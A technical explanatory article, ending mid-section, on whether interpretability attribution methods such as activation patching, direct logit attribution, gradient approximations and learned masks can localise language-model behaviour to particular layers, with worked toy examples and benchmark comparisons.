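# Whether interpretability attributions localise model behaviour to particular layers, and what layer-level intervention assumes

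## Layers, the residual stream and four meanings of "localised"

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work on language models looks for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour, such as completing a fact, refusing a request or picking the right name in a sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this search localisation and count it among the field's basic goals. Attribution methods score each part by how much it contributes to the behaviour. Language models are built as a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), so researchers often add up the scores within each layer and report that a behaviour is localised in, say, the middle layers. Others can then use that result to choose where to edit the model's weights or change its internal state in order to alter the behaviour.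 Whether the result supports that choice depends on what the researchers meant by "layer" and "localised", because both words have several meanings.

### What a layer does

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Each layer adds to that vector in two steps. An attention block, made of attention heads that run in parallel, first carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

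Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector as a "residual stream" through which all the layers communicate. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to it by adding its output back in. If x(l) is the stream at one token position as it enters layer l, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

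The MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has written to it, so MLP(l) depends on x(l) + attention(l) and not on x(l) alone. Number the layers from 0 to L−1, start from the embedding x(0), and substitute the equation into itself once per layer:

x(L) = x(0) + [attention(0) + MLP(0)] + … + [attention(L−1) + MLP(L−1)]

The final state is the embedding plus everything the layers added to it. The unembedding is linear, so the logits split up the same way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum of one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP block. Attribution by layer looks natural because each layer contributes its own terms to the answer's logit.

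The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can treat this operation as linear only while holding its scale factor constant, and that factor depends on the whole vector. More seriously, each layer computes its write from the writes before it, so deleting what layer 3 added also changes what layers 4, 5 and 6 add. The sum therefore describes a completed run but does not predict what the model would do with a layer missing.

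### The state after a layer and the write of a layer

Papers use "layer 12" for both the residual state after layer 12, which holds everything written up to that point, and the layer write, which is only what layer 12 added.

Suppose a model has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The embedding contributes nothing to the score of the right answer, and the layer writes contribute 0, 3, 0 and −1, so the score in the residual state after each layer is 0, 3, 3 and 2. A researcher who inspects the residual states will correctly find the answer present after layers 1, 2 and 3, while a colleague who inspects the layer writes from the same run will, also correctly, find it only in layer 1 and see that layer 3 lowered its score.

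Residual states give such long plateaus because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer actively deletes it. (They saw hints that some heads and neurons do delete, by writing the negative of what they read.)

The difference matters just as much when researchers intervene. In activation patching, they replace an internal value in one run with its value from another run and see how the output changes. If they replace the residual state at every token position, the output becomes that of the other run, because all later computation starts from that state. This is true at any layer, so every layer would get a perfect score. Patching the state at a single position helps show where the relevant information is at that depth, but the layer that wrote it there may be much earlier.

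Patching a single write narrows down the location without fully isolating the layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a component taken from layer N of an intact run has received input from intact versions of everything in layers 0 to N−1. Its output therefore includes the results of those earlier computations.

### A pair of prompts and a logit difference

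To score a part, one needs a number for the behaviour and something to compare it with. Zhang and Nanda use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and a corrupted twin, "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The usual measure is the logit difference:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

The procedure takes three runs. The first processes the clean prompt and stores its internal values. The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third processes the corrupted prompt again, with one internal value swapped for the stored clean one. The score of the swapped part is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

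score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In a made-up example where the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A change that raises both cities' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, so the measure excludes many effects unrelated to choosing between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of "Paris" partly because probability can miss components that hurt the right answer.

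This kind of score depends on the pair of prompts as well as the layer. Heimersheim and Nanda vary the prompt paired with "The Colosseum is in". Comparing the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian translation picks out the parts that track the language, but may miss those that recall facts, because the comparison cannot detect processing that both prompts share. "Factual recall is localised at layer l" is therefore shorthand for a statement about one contrast, one measure and one set of prompts.

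### Four claims in one phrase

Even with the prompts and the measure fixed, the sentence "behaviour B is localised at layer l" can make any of these claims:

1. B is decodable at layer l. An outside classifier, called a probe, can predict B from the residual state there.
2. Layer l writes B. What the layer adds to the stream pushes directly towards the output in question.
3. Layer l has a causal effect on B. Removing its contribution weakens the behaviour, or restoring it brings the behaviour back.
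4. Layer l controls B. Somebody who intervenes there, for instance by adding a chosen vector to the stream, can turn the behaviour up or down.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) offer a way to sort these in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability claims. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The first rung, association, involves observing that two things occur together. The second, intervention, involves changing one thing and recording what happens to the other. The third, the counterfactual rung, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above.

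Their running example is refusal. If the activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal). For a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, the counterfactual claim is that a specific change to the activations would have produced a refusal.

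Decodability is an associational claim. So is the claim that a layer writes the behaviour, at least by Joshi and colleagues' criterion, because the researcher only does arithmetic on an unmodified run. Causal effect and control are both interventional claims, but they involve different interventions. Patching inserts a value that the model produced on another prompt, while steering inserts a vector that the researcher built, at a strength the researcher chose. The ladder alone does not separate these two claims, which is why Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state the class of interventions they have in mind.

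Their account of the counterfactual rung is more debatable. They hold that patching performs only the middle step of a counterfactual inference, and that the rest requires a structural model of what stays fixed. But a forward pass is deterministic, and anyone can rerun it on the same prompt with one value changed, which seems to answer the literal question about that prompt. The objection is stronger against statements such as "layer 5 encodes location", where the intervention is supposed to change a concept but actually changes a list of numbers.

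Loose wording of this sort is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports, such as describing a patching result with the verb "encodes" or as "the circuit". Coding conventional phrases more strictly lowered the figure to 47%. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately, so the share can't be stated much more precisely than roughly half. The study measured phrasing and did not assess whether the findings were right.

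### How the claims come apart

The best documented mismatch is information that can be decoded from a model's internal states but does not affect its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model. A linear probe reads parts of speech from BERT's internal states with over 97% accuracy, yet when Elazar and colleagues removed that information in 2021, the model's ability to predict words hardly changed. *HeadEdit* (2026) reports a starker case in Qwen3-4B, where randomly chosen subspaces of the final hidden state predicted the model's behaviour better as they grew larger, but editing along them did almost nothing. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such representations as possibly "epiphenomenal".

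Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a reason for the mismatch. They measured how strongly the output of four language models responds to small changes to the residual state in different directions. The response was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions available, and the directions varied with the context. A probe can use all the other dimensions too, so it can succeed on information to which the remaining layers barely respond.

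A layer can have a causal effect on an answer without writing it, as in a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Only layer 1 writes the answer, but corrupting the output of the layer 0 head makes the answer disappear.

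The same circuit shows that "causal effect" can mean two things, depending on whether a component is removed or restored. If the model is run on random words, restoring only the head's output has no effect, because the embedding of "Peace" is still wrong, whereas restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. So both layers matter by the removal test, but only layer 1 does by the restoration test. When either of two components is enough on its own, the pattern reverses, because removing one changes nothing while restoring one repairs everything. A layer can therefore write the answer on every run and still look dispensable in an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring as a test of whether a component is sufficient and removing as a test of whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" more strictly, placing it on the counterfactual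 rung, but they also recommend running both tests.

A researcher can control a behaviour from a layer that plays no special part in it. The residual stream is additive, so a vector that favours the words of a refusal can travel from almost any layer to the unembedding, provided that no later layer cancels it. A successful push shows that the researcher can control refusal from that layer. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, it does not show that the model has an internal variable for refusal, let alone one at that layer. A causal effect does not guarantee control either. In the toy circuit, layer 0 is necessary for "Prize", but supplying its output alone produces nothing. Shafran and Geva found that pushing along a direction associated with a concept can even suppress the concept in contexts where the direction points the wrong way.

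### Find the layer, then intervene

Much practical work does not distinguish between the four claims. It assumes that one should find where the model determines a behaviour and then intervene there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reflect this assumption in the title of their survey of more than 200 papers, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They put locating methods first, as "laying the foundation" for steering. Shafran and Geva describe the same expectation as standard but add that it often fails in practice. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis to test, namely that once researchers have localised a piece of information, its representation should be a useful point of control.

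Three kinds of intervention rely on localisation. Weight editing changes some of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to, for example, a question about a landmark. ROME, a 2022 method, does this at layers whose choice was informed by patching experiments. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, usually at one layer or a few, which somebody has to pick. Unlearning tries to make a model lose a body of knowledge, such as instructions for a weapon, and some versions retrain only the layers thought to hold it.

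Model editing, steering and unlearning use evidence about layers in different ways. Someone who edits a model based on patching has evidence that a layer's activations affected the output on certain prompts, but changes weights that operate on every prompt. Someone who picks a steering layer by probe accuracy relies on an association, without causal evidence, to decide where to control the model. In unlearning, the serious error is to overlook redundancy, because knowledge removed from one layer may survive in another, and a test that only restores activations would not reveal it.

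## How attribution methods score the parts of a network

Attribution methods differ in what they count as a contribution, which a made-up three-layer network can illustrate. Its residual stream holds a single number, which starts at 0 and ends as the output. Layer 1 writes 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Layer 2 adds a copy of the stream's current value, and layer 3 subtracts half of the current value. On the clean input, the stream goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, then back to 2. On the corrupted input, it stays at 0.

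| Layer | Layer write | Stream afterwards | Direct attribution | Fall in output when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Direct attribution measures what a layer itself adds to the model's output, while ablation removes the layer's contribution, recomputes every later layer, and measures what the output loses.

### Reading scores off the residual stream

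The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual state after a given layer, as if the model ended there. In the toy network it gives 2, 4 and 2. To see what one layer changed, a researcher has to compare neighbouring values. The lens assumes that the middle layers already express the answer in the directions the unembedding uses.

Direct logit attribution uses the layer write, or the output of a single head or neuron, in place of the whole state. The score is a dot product:

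direct score = component output · unembedding vector of the answer token

To score a logit difference, one first subtracts the wrong answer's unembedding vector from the right answer's. The method takes very little compute because a single forward pass supplies every component's output. The scores add up to the logit if one holds the normalisation factor constant. In the toy network, the scores are 2, 2 and −2, which sum to the output of 2.

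Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that the method misses effects that run through later layers, which makes the scores of early layers hard to interpret. A component that writes at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the logits at the last position, because only a later attention head can carry its output there. For example, the layer 0 head in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit would score zero, although the answer depends on it.

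### Replacing a part and rerunning the model

Ablation and activation patching measure this dependence by experiment. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a part n on an output measure L as

effect(n) = L(clean run with n set to its corrupted value) − L(clean run)

Everything after n recomputes. A part that supports the answer gets a negative effect, so the table above reverses the sign.

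In the toy network, removing layer 1's write leaves the later layers nothing to copy or subtract, so the output falls from 2 to 0. Removing layer 2's write leaves 2 in the stream, and layer 3 subtracts 1, so the output falls to 1. Removing layer 3's write raises the output to 4.

The two methods score layer 2 differently because layer 3 subtracts half of its input. Layer 2 adds 2, which makes layer 3 subtract 1 more than it otherwise would. Direct attribution gives layer 2 a score of 2 and counts the whole subtraction against layer 3, while ablation counts the extra 1 against layer 2 and gives it a score of 1.

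The direct and ablation scores agree for layer 3 because no layer follows it, and for layer 1 because its indirect effects happen to cancel. Layer 1 contributes 2 directly, 1 through layer 2 (after layer 3 halves layer 2's copy), and −1 through layer 3. If layer 3 subtracted a quarter of the stream instead of half, layer 1's ablation score would be 3 while its direct score stayed at 2. The ablation scores also add up to 1 although the output is 2, because an effect that runs through several layers counts towards the score of each.

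In a real model, unlike in this network, replacing a write with zero can give a different result from replacing it with its corrupted value. A component might never produce zero, or its average over many prompts, by itself. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses values that the component produces on a counterfactual prompt. Optimal ablation uses a replacement value trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

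In causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in the work behind ROME, the researcher stores the internal values of a normal run, then adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"). The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored value at one layer and token position. The score is how much of the answer's probability returns. The method needs no second prompt, but noise can put the model into states that no text would produce. Because the method restores values, it tests sufficiency in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense, so a layer the answer depends on can still score low.

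Patching takes a lot of compute because each part needs its own forward pass for every pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate part. Patching all of them would still test only one part at a time. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that, because parts interact, a complete account would need to test every combination of them, or 2^n runs for n parts.

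### Approximating a patch with gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an internal value is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the clean and the corrupted value estimates what a patch would do:

score(h) = (h clean − h corrupted) · ∂LD/∂h

One attribution method takes the gradient on the clean run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues trace its formula to input times gradient, a 2017 method that interpretability researchers later rediscovered and named attribution patching. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score every part of the model.

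In the toy network, the gradients are 1, 0.5 and 1. Layer 2 doubles an extra unit from layer 1 and layer 3 halves the result, so the output rises by 1. Layer 3 also halves an extra unit from layer 2, while an extra unit from layer 3 reaches the output unchanged. Multiplying the gradients by the changes of 2, 2 and −2 gives 2, 1 and −2, which are exactly the ablation scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections in the same way, by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. It splits layer 1's score into the pieces described above: 2 for its connection to the output, 1 for its connection to layer 2 and −1 for its connection to layer 3.

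The match is exact because the toy network is linear. Transformers are nonlinear, and Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important parts of them for two main reasons. One is saturation, where the function is so flat at the clean value that the gradient is close to zero. The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total drops to 0.1, and an important neuron is ranked too low.

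GradDrop, a remedy for cancellation, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute scores, which requires one backward pass per layer. The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is a little mixed. Among the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, two nodes had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

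Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient scores as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked parts exactly. This reveals which of those parts have scores that are too high, but it misses parts whose scores are wrongly near zero, because they are never patched. So they also patch random groups of the remaining parts, which puts a statistical limit on how much the filter could have missed.

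Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

score(h) = (h clean − h corrupted) · average of ∂LD/∂h over the m points

If an output equals h² and h rises from 0 to 2, the true change in the output is 4. The gradient at the clean end, where h is 2, is 4, so input times gradient gives 8, twice the true change. The average gradient along the whole path is 2, and multiplying it by the change in h gives the correct 4. Averaging the gradient at only five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) gives an estimate of 4.8. Each point needs a backward pass, so accuracy depends on how many passes one can run.

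EAP-IG combines this averaging with EAP. One version moves the input embeddings in small steps (five in Mueller and colleagues' experiments). Another moves the internal activations layer by layer, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Arora, Acharya and colleagues consider the usual formula for internal parts technically incorrect because it multiplies the average gradient by the part's total change, instead of multiplying each gradient by the change during that step. In practice they found that the two calculations give strongly similar results. Expected gradients, a related method that needs less computation, uses one random point on the path for each example and averages over the dataset.

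### Relevance propagation

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass but changes the gradient. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe it as taking gradients in a replacement model, which gives the same output on the input at hand but has linear operations where the original has nonlinear ones. The rules for a Llama model treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

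- Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, and RelP holds that size fixed.
- The SiLU activation function multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(x) fixed.
- An attention head adds up information from earlier tokens using attention weights, and RelP holds the weights fixed.

Where the network multiplies two computed values, as in gated MLP blocks, RelP applies a "half rule", which halves the gradient to avoid counting the same credit twice. The score is still the change in a part multiplied by the gradient in the replacement model. The toy network has nothing to linearise, so RelP again gives 2, 1 and −2.

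These rules conserve credit from one layer to the next. In the toy network, the stream after layer 2 has a value of 4, and each unit of that value gets 0.5 credit, for a total of 2. The stream after layer 3 has a value of 2, and each unit gets 1 credit, which also totals 2. The total is the same at every depth, but the scores of the three layer writes sum to 1, so the layers' scores are not shares of a fixed total even though credit is conserved.

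Arora, Wu and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". About 200 MLP neurons found by RelP were almost enough to reproduce the model's preference when the other neurons were fixed at their average values. Fixing those 200 at their averages instead nearly eliminated the preference. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all the settings they tried, and it needed one backward pass rather than ten.

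An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys. RelP holds these weights fixed, so it passes no credit back through the queries and keys. A component that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends therefore scores zero, and RelP and EAP-IG can pick out different components for the same behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tried letting ordinary gradients through the queries and keys, but this breaks the conservation property. AttnLRP, another method in the same family, splits the credit between the attention weights and the content that the head moves.

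Jantsch and colleagues take a similar approach without a corrupted prompt. Their method starts from the answer's unembedding vector and carries it backwards through the network, so that its dot product with any earlier component's output includes that output's indirect effects. This extends direct logit attribution to the early layers and takes one forward and one backward pass, but it also depends on a linear approximation of how the model computes attention weights.

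### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid both patches and gradients. They view each residual state y as a sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, one for the incoming stream and one for each update, and score each vector by how close it is to the sum:

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / sum of all proximities

Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The procedure starts at the final state, keeps the incoming connections whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to the states they come from, and repeats. It requires one forward pass and took 5 seconds on 50 examples of a name-prediction task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching.

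The formula works poorly for components that push against the result. At layer 2 of the toy network, it divides the credit evenly between the incoming 2 and the added 2. At layer 3, the incoming 4 and the write of −2 both have a proximity of zero to their sum of 2, so the importance of each is 0/0. The formula will rarely fail so completely on real states, which have thousands of dimensions, but it still gives no credit to a vector that mostly opposes the total.

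Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because people choose the contrast prompts. Their example is a prompt of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work used start years ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita find that the heads that matter for the comparison matter just as much on those prompts, because the model still has to pick a number above 01. The same heads matter less when the start year ends in 00.

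This is a good reason to choose contrasts carefully, but a weaker objection to using them at all. Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. Information flow routes avoid the need to choose a contrast by finding everything that contributed, including heads active on almost any text. But Ferrando and Voita themselves subtract the results for a contrasting prompt to isolate the heads specific to a task. Their method also never tests what happens when a component changes.

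### Learning which parts to keep

Mask learning treats attribution as an optimisation problem. Each part gets a number α between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its own computation it keeps:

value used = α × (what the part computes) + (1 − α) × (its value on the corrupted input)

Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the behaviour while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. Since the masks act on many parts at once, the result can reflect interactions that patching one part at a time misses. However, training is unstable and the penalty needs careful tuning. Each mask also targets one circuit size, so finding circuits of several sizes requires training several masks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues put the compute needed for this at about 50 times that of their own method.

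That method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a single ranking for all sizes and drops the penalty. Every part starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of parts.
2. Find the constant c for which the values σ(score + c), added up over all parts, equal k. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
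3. Use those values as the mask, run the model, and measure how well it keeps the clean answer.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the mask values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. As the budget grows, every part keeps more of its computation and the parts stay in the same order. The circuits nest inside one another like Russian dolls, hence the name. Because the budget changes at every step, a part gets a high score by being useful in circuits of many sizes.

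Arora, Acharya and colleagues also show that after one step of plain gradient descent from zero, the method's expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients with the average subtracted and the middle of the path weighted most heavily. Further training moves the scores away from that starting point, because the model then runs with the mask they have produced. The researchers also apply the method to a model's weights.

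### A common test

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced, lets researchers compare these methods on the same prompts. One of its two tracks tests how well a method finds circuits. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark pairs each with tasks it can do:

- indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
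- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, in an easy and a challenge set.

A method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked share, from 0.1% up to 100%, and gives the rest their values on the counterfactual prompt. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

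f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve of f against circuit size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

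The toy network shows why both CPR and CMD are needed. Layer 1 alone outputs 2, so f is 1. If the circuit can have two layers, the best choice for CPR is layers 1 and 2, which output 4 and give f = 2. The best choice for CMD is layers 1 and 3, which output 1 and give f = 0.5, closer to the full model. A researcher who wants a high CPR adds layer 3 last because it lowers the output, even though it is part of how the network behaves.

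Among Mueller and colleagues' baselines, EAP-IG on the inputs did best on average. Exact patching of every connection did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.03. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching separated the true connections from the rest less well than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it runs slowly, but they also suspect that the effect of removing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

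Methods that rank whole components did worse than those that rank connections, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. A layer is coarser still, so a good score for a circuit of connections is weak evidence of how well choosing layers would work.

A shared task in 2025 brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods' scores raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG on the inputs. Another team obtained strong CMD scores by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in September 2026 that it averaged 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

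### What a high score leaves open

Circuit size runs from 0 to 1, so CPR is roughly the average faithfulness over all sizes, and circuits that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, because they leave out parts that work against it. By the definition of CMD, those same circuits must be at least 4.6 away from the model on average. By the same arithmetic, EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 cannot describe the same set of circuits. Matryoshka Attribution trains its scores to maximise the logit difference, which is also what CPR adds up. Its result is therefore good evidence that it finds the parts that promote an answer, but much weaker evidence that those parts make up the model's own procedure.

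Arora, Acharya and colleagues make two criticisms of CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. The benchmark also tests many small circuits but measures area on a linear scale, so circuits of up to a tenth of the model cover only a tenth of the axis. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

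They propose a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight. It counts how often the right answer beats the counterfactual one, but not by how much. On this measure, the standard version of their method either scores best or comes close behind integrated gradients, depending on the kind of part. Sampling small budgets more often makes the method beat integrated gradients, but lowers its CPR somewhat. The method's lead is therefore much smaller when the size of the margin is ignored.

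When Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared their method with the weaker gradient methods, the rankings differed clearly for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. This matters for layers because each layer has only one MLP block, so that block's score can determine how important the whole layer looks.

A faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by four automated methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the same answer as the model. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model less often. They attribute this to what they call context distortion. The replacement values alter the inputs to the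 parts kept in a circuit, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit those values. In the toy network, layer 2 on its own would copy a zero and appear to contribute nothing.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the replacement values. For circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing known ones, the score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs on a year-comparison task when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Their check on new prompts used values from other prompts, so part of the increase may only reflect different replacements producing different rankings. With matching replacements, the wrongly preferred circuits lost a modest 1 to 4 percentage points of agreement on average across the four language-model tasks, and the benchmark's counterfactual replacements are closer to this case than to zeros. Another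 experiment gives stronger evidence for context distortion. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings that had persisted.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that a complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to changes near the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each part, each part gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties. The toy network is a much milder example. Direct attribution is complete there, since 2 + 2 − 2 equals the output, but it wrongly suggests that removing layer 2 would lower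 the output by 2.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues reply that their method has neither property. Adding the same constant to every score changes the sum but leaves every mask the same, so the sum carries no information about the output. If the method is trained on a single part, the budget fixes that part's mask value whatever its score, so the score stays at 0 and cannot match the score the part gets alongside others. They add that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended methods that optimise directly for the task at hand, as theirs does. The reply shows that the theorem does not cover Matryoshka Attribution, but it does not show that the method works. Whether the scores predict the effect of a given intervention depends on the training objective, and the method is trained to keep the logit difference high, not to predict the effect of an edit or a steering vector.

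## How part scores are combined into a score for a layer

An attribution method gives each head, MLP block or neuron a score, often a separate one at every token position, and researchers usually repeat the calculation over many prompts. To say that a behaviour depends on layer 12, they have to reduce these scores to one per layer, and how they do this can change which layer ranks first. They can add the scores with or without their signs, count how many of a layer's parts rank near the top, take the maximum or the mean over tokens, average over prompts, or patch several adjacent layers at once.

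### Adding or counting the parts of a layer

Take three made-up layers with four attention heads each. The last two rows rank the heads by the absolute size of their scores.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head scores | +3, −3, 0, 0 | +1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Absolute sum | 6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Share of the top 3 heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
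| Share of the top 7 heads | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |

Layer A ranks first by absolute sum and last by signed sum. If the heads' effects add up, removing all of layer A changes nothing, so its signed sum of 0 is the right score for someone who plans to intervene on whole layers. But that score makes layer A look inactive, even though removing either of its active heads alone would shift the output by 3. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found a similar split in a network that classifies reviews by sentiment, where most filters (groups of neurons) contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

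Adding absolute scores accumulates noise, because positive and negative scores can't cancel. If 10,000 neurons each score 0.001 with a random sign, their signed sum is typically around 0.1 in size, but their absolute sum is 10. The absolute sum also depends on how finely the researcher divides the layer. An MLP block scored as one unit might get +1, while the absolute scores of its neurons add up to 50. An absolute sum over heads and neurons together therefore tends to give more weight to whichever component the researcher has divided into the most parts.

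Even a signed sum can differ from the effect of the whole layer, because the MLP block's input includes the attention block's output. Suppose the stream is 0 when it enters a layer, the attention block adds 1, and the MLP block adds a copy of its input, so the layer outputs 2. Removing only the attention block lowers the output by 2, and removing only the MLP block lowers it by 1. These effects sum to 3, but removing both blocks lowers the output by only 2.

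Counting how many of the top-scoring heads are in each layer avoids adding their scores but ignores how large those scores are. In the table, layer A leads when the top three heads are counted, and layer C leads when the top seven are. Some researchers use a threshold instead of a fixed number of heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. On the name-prediction task, this rule found at most one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, whether they measured probability or logit difference. A count of detected heads would therefore give too low a score to the layers that contain the others.

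Enrichment adjusts the count for the number of parts in a layer:

enrichment = (share of the top-k parts found in the layer) / (share of all parts found in the layer)

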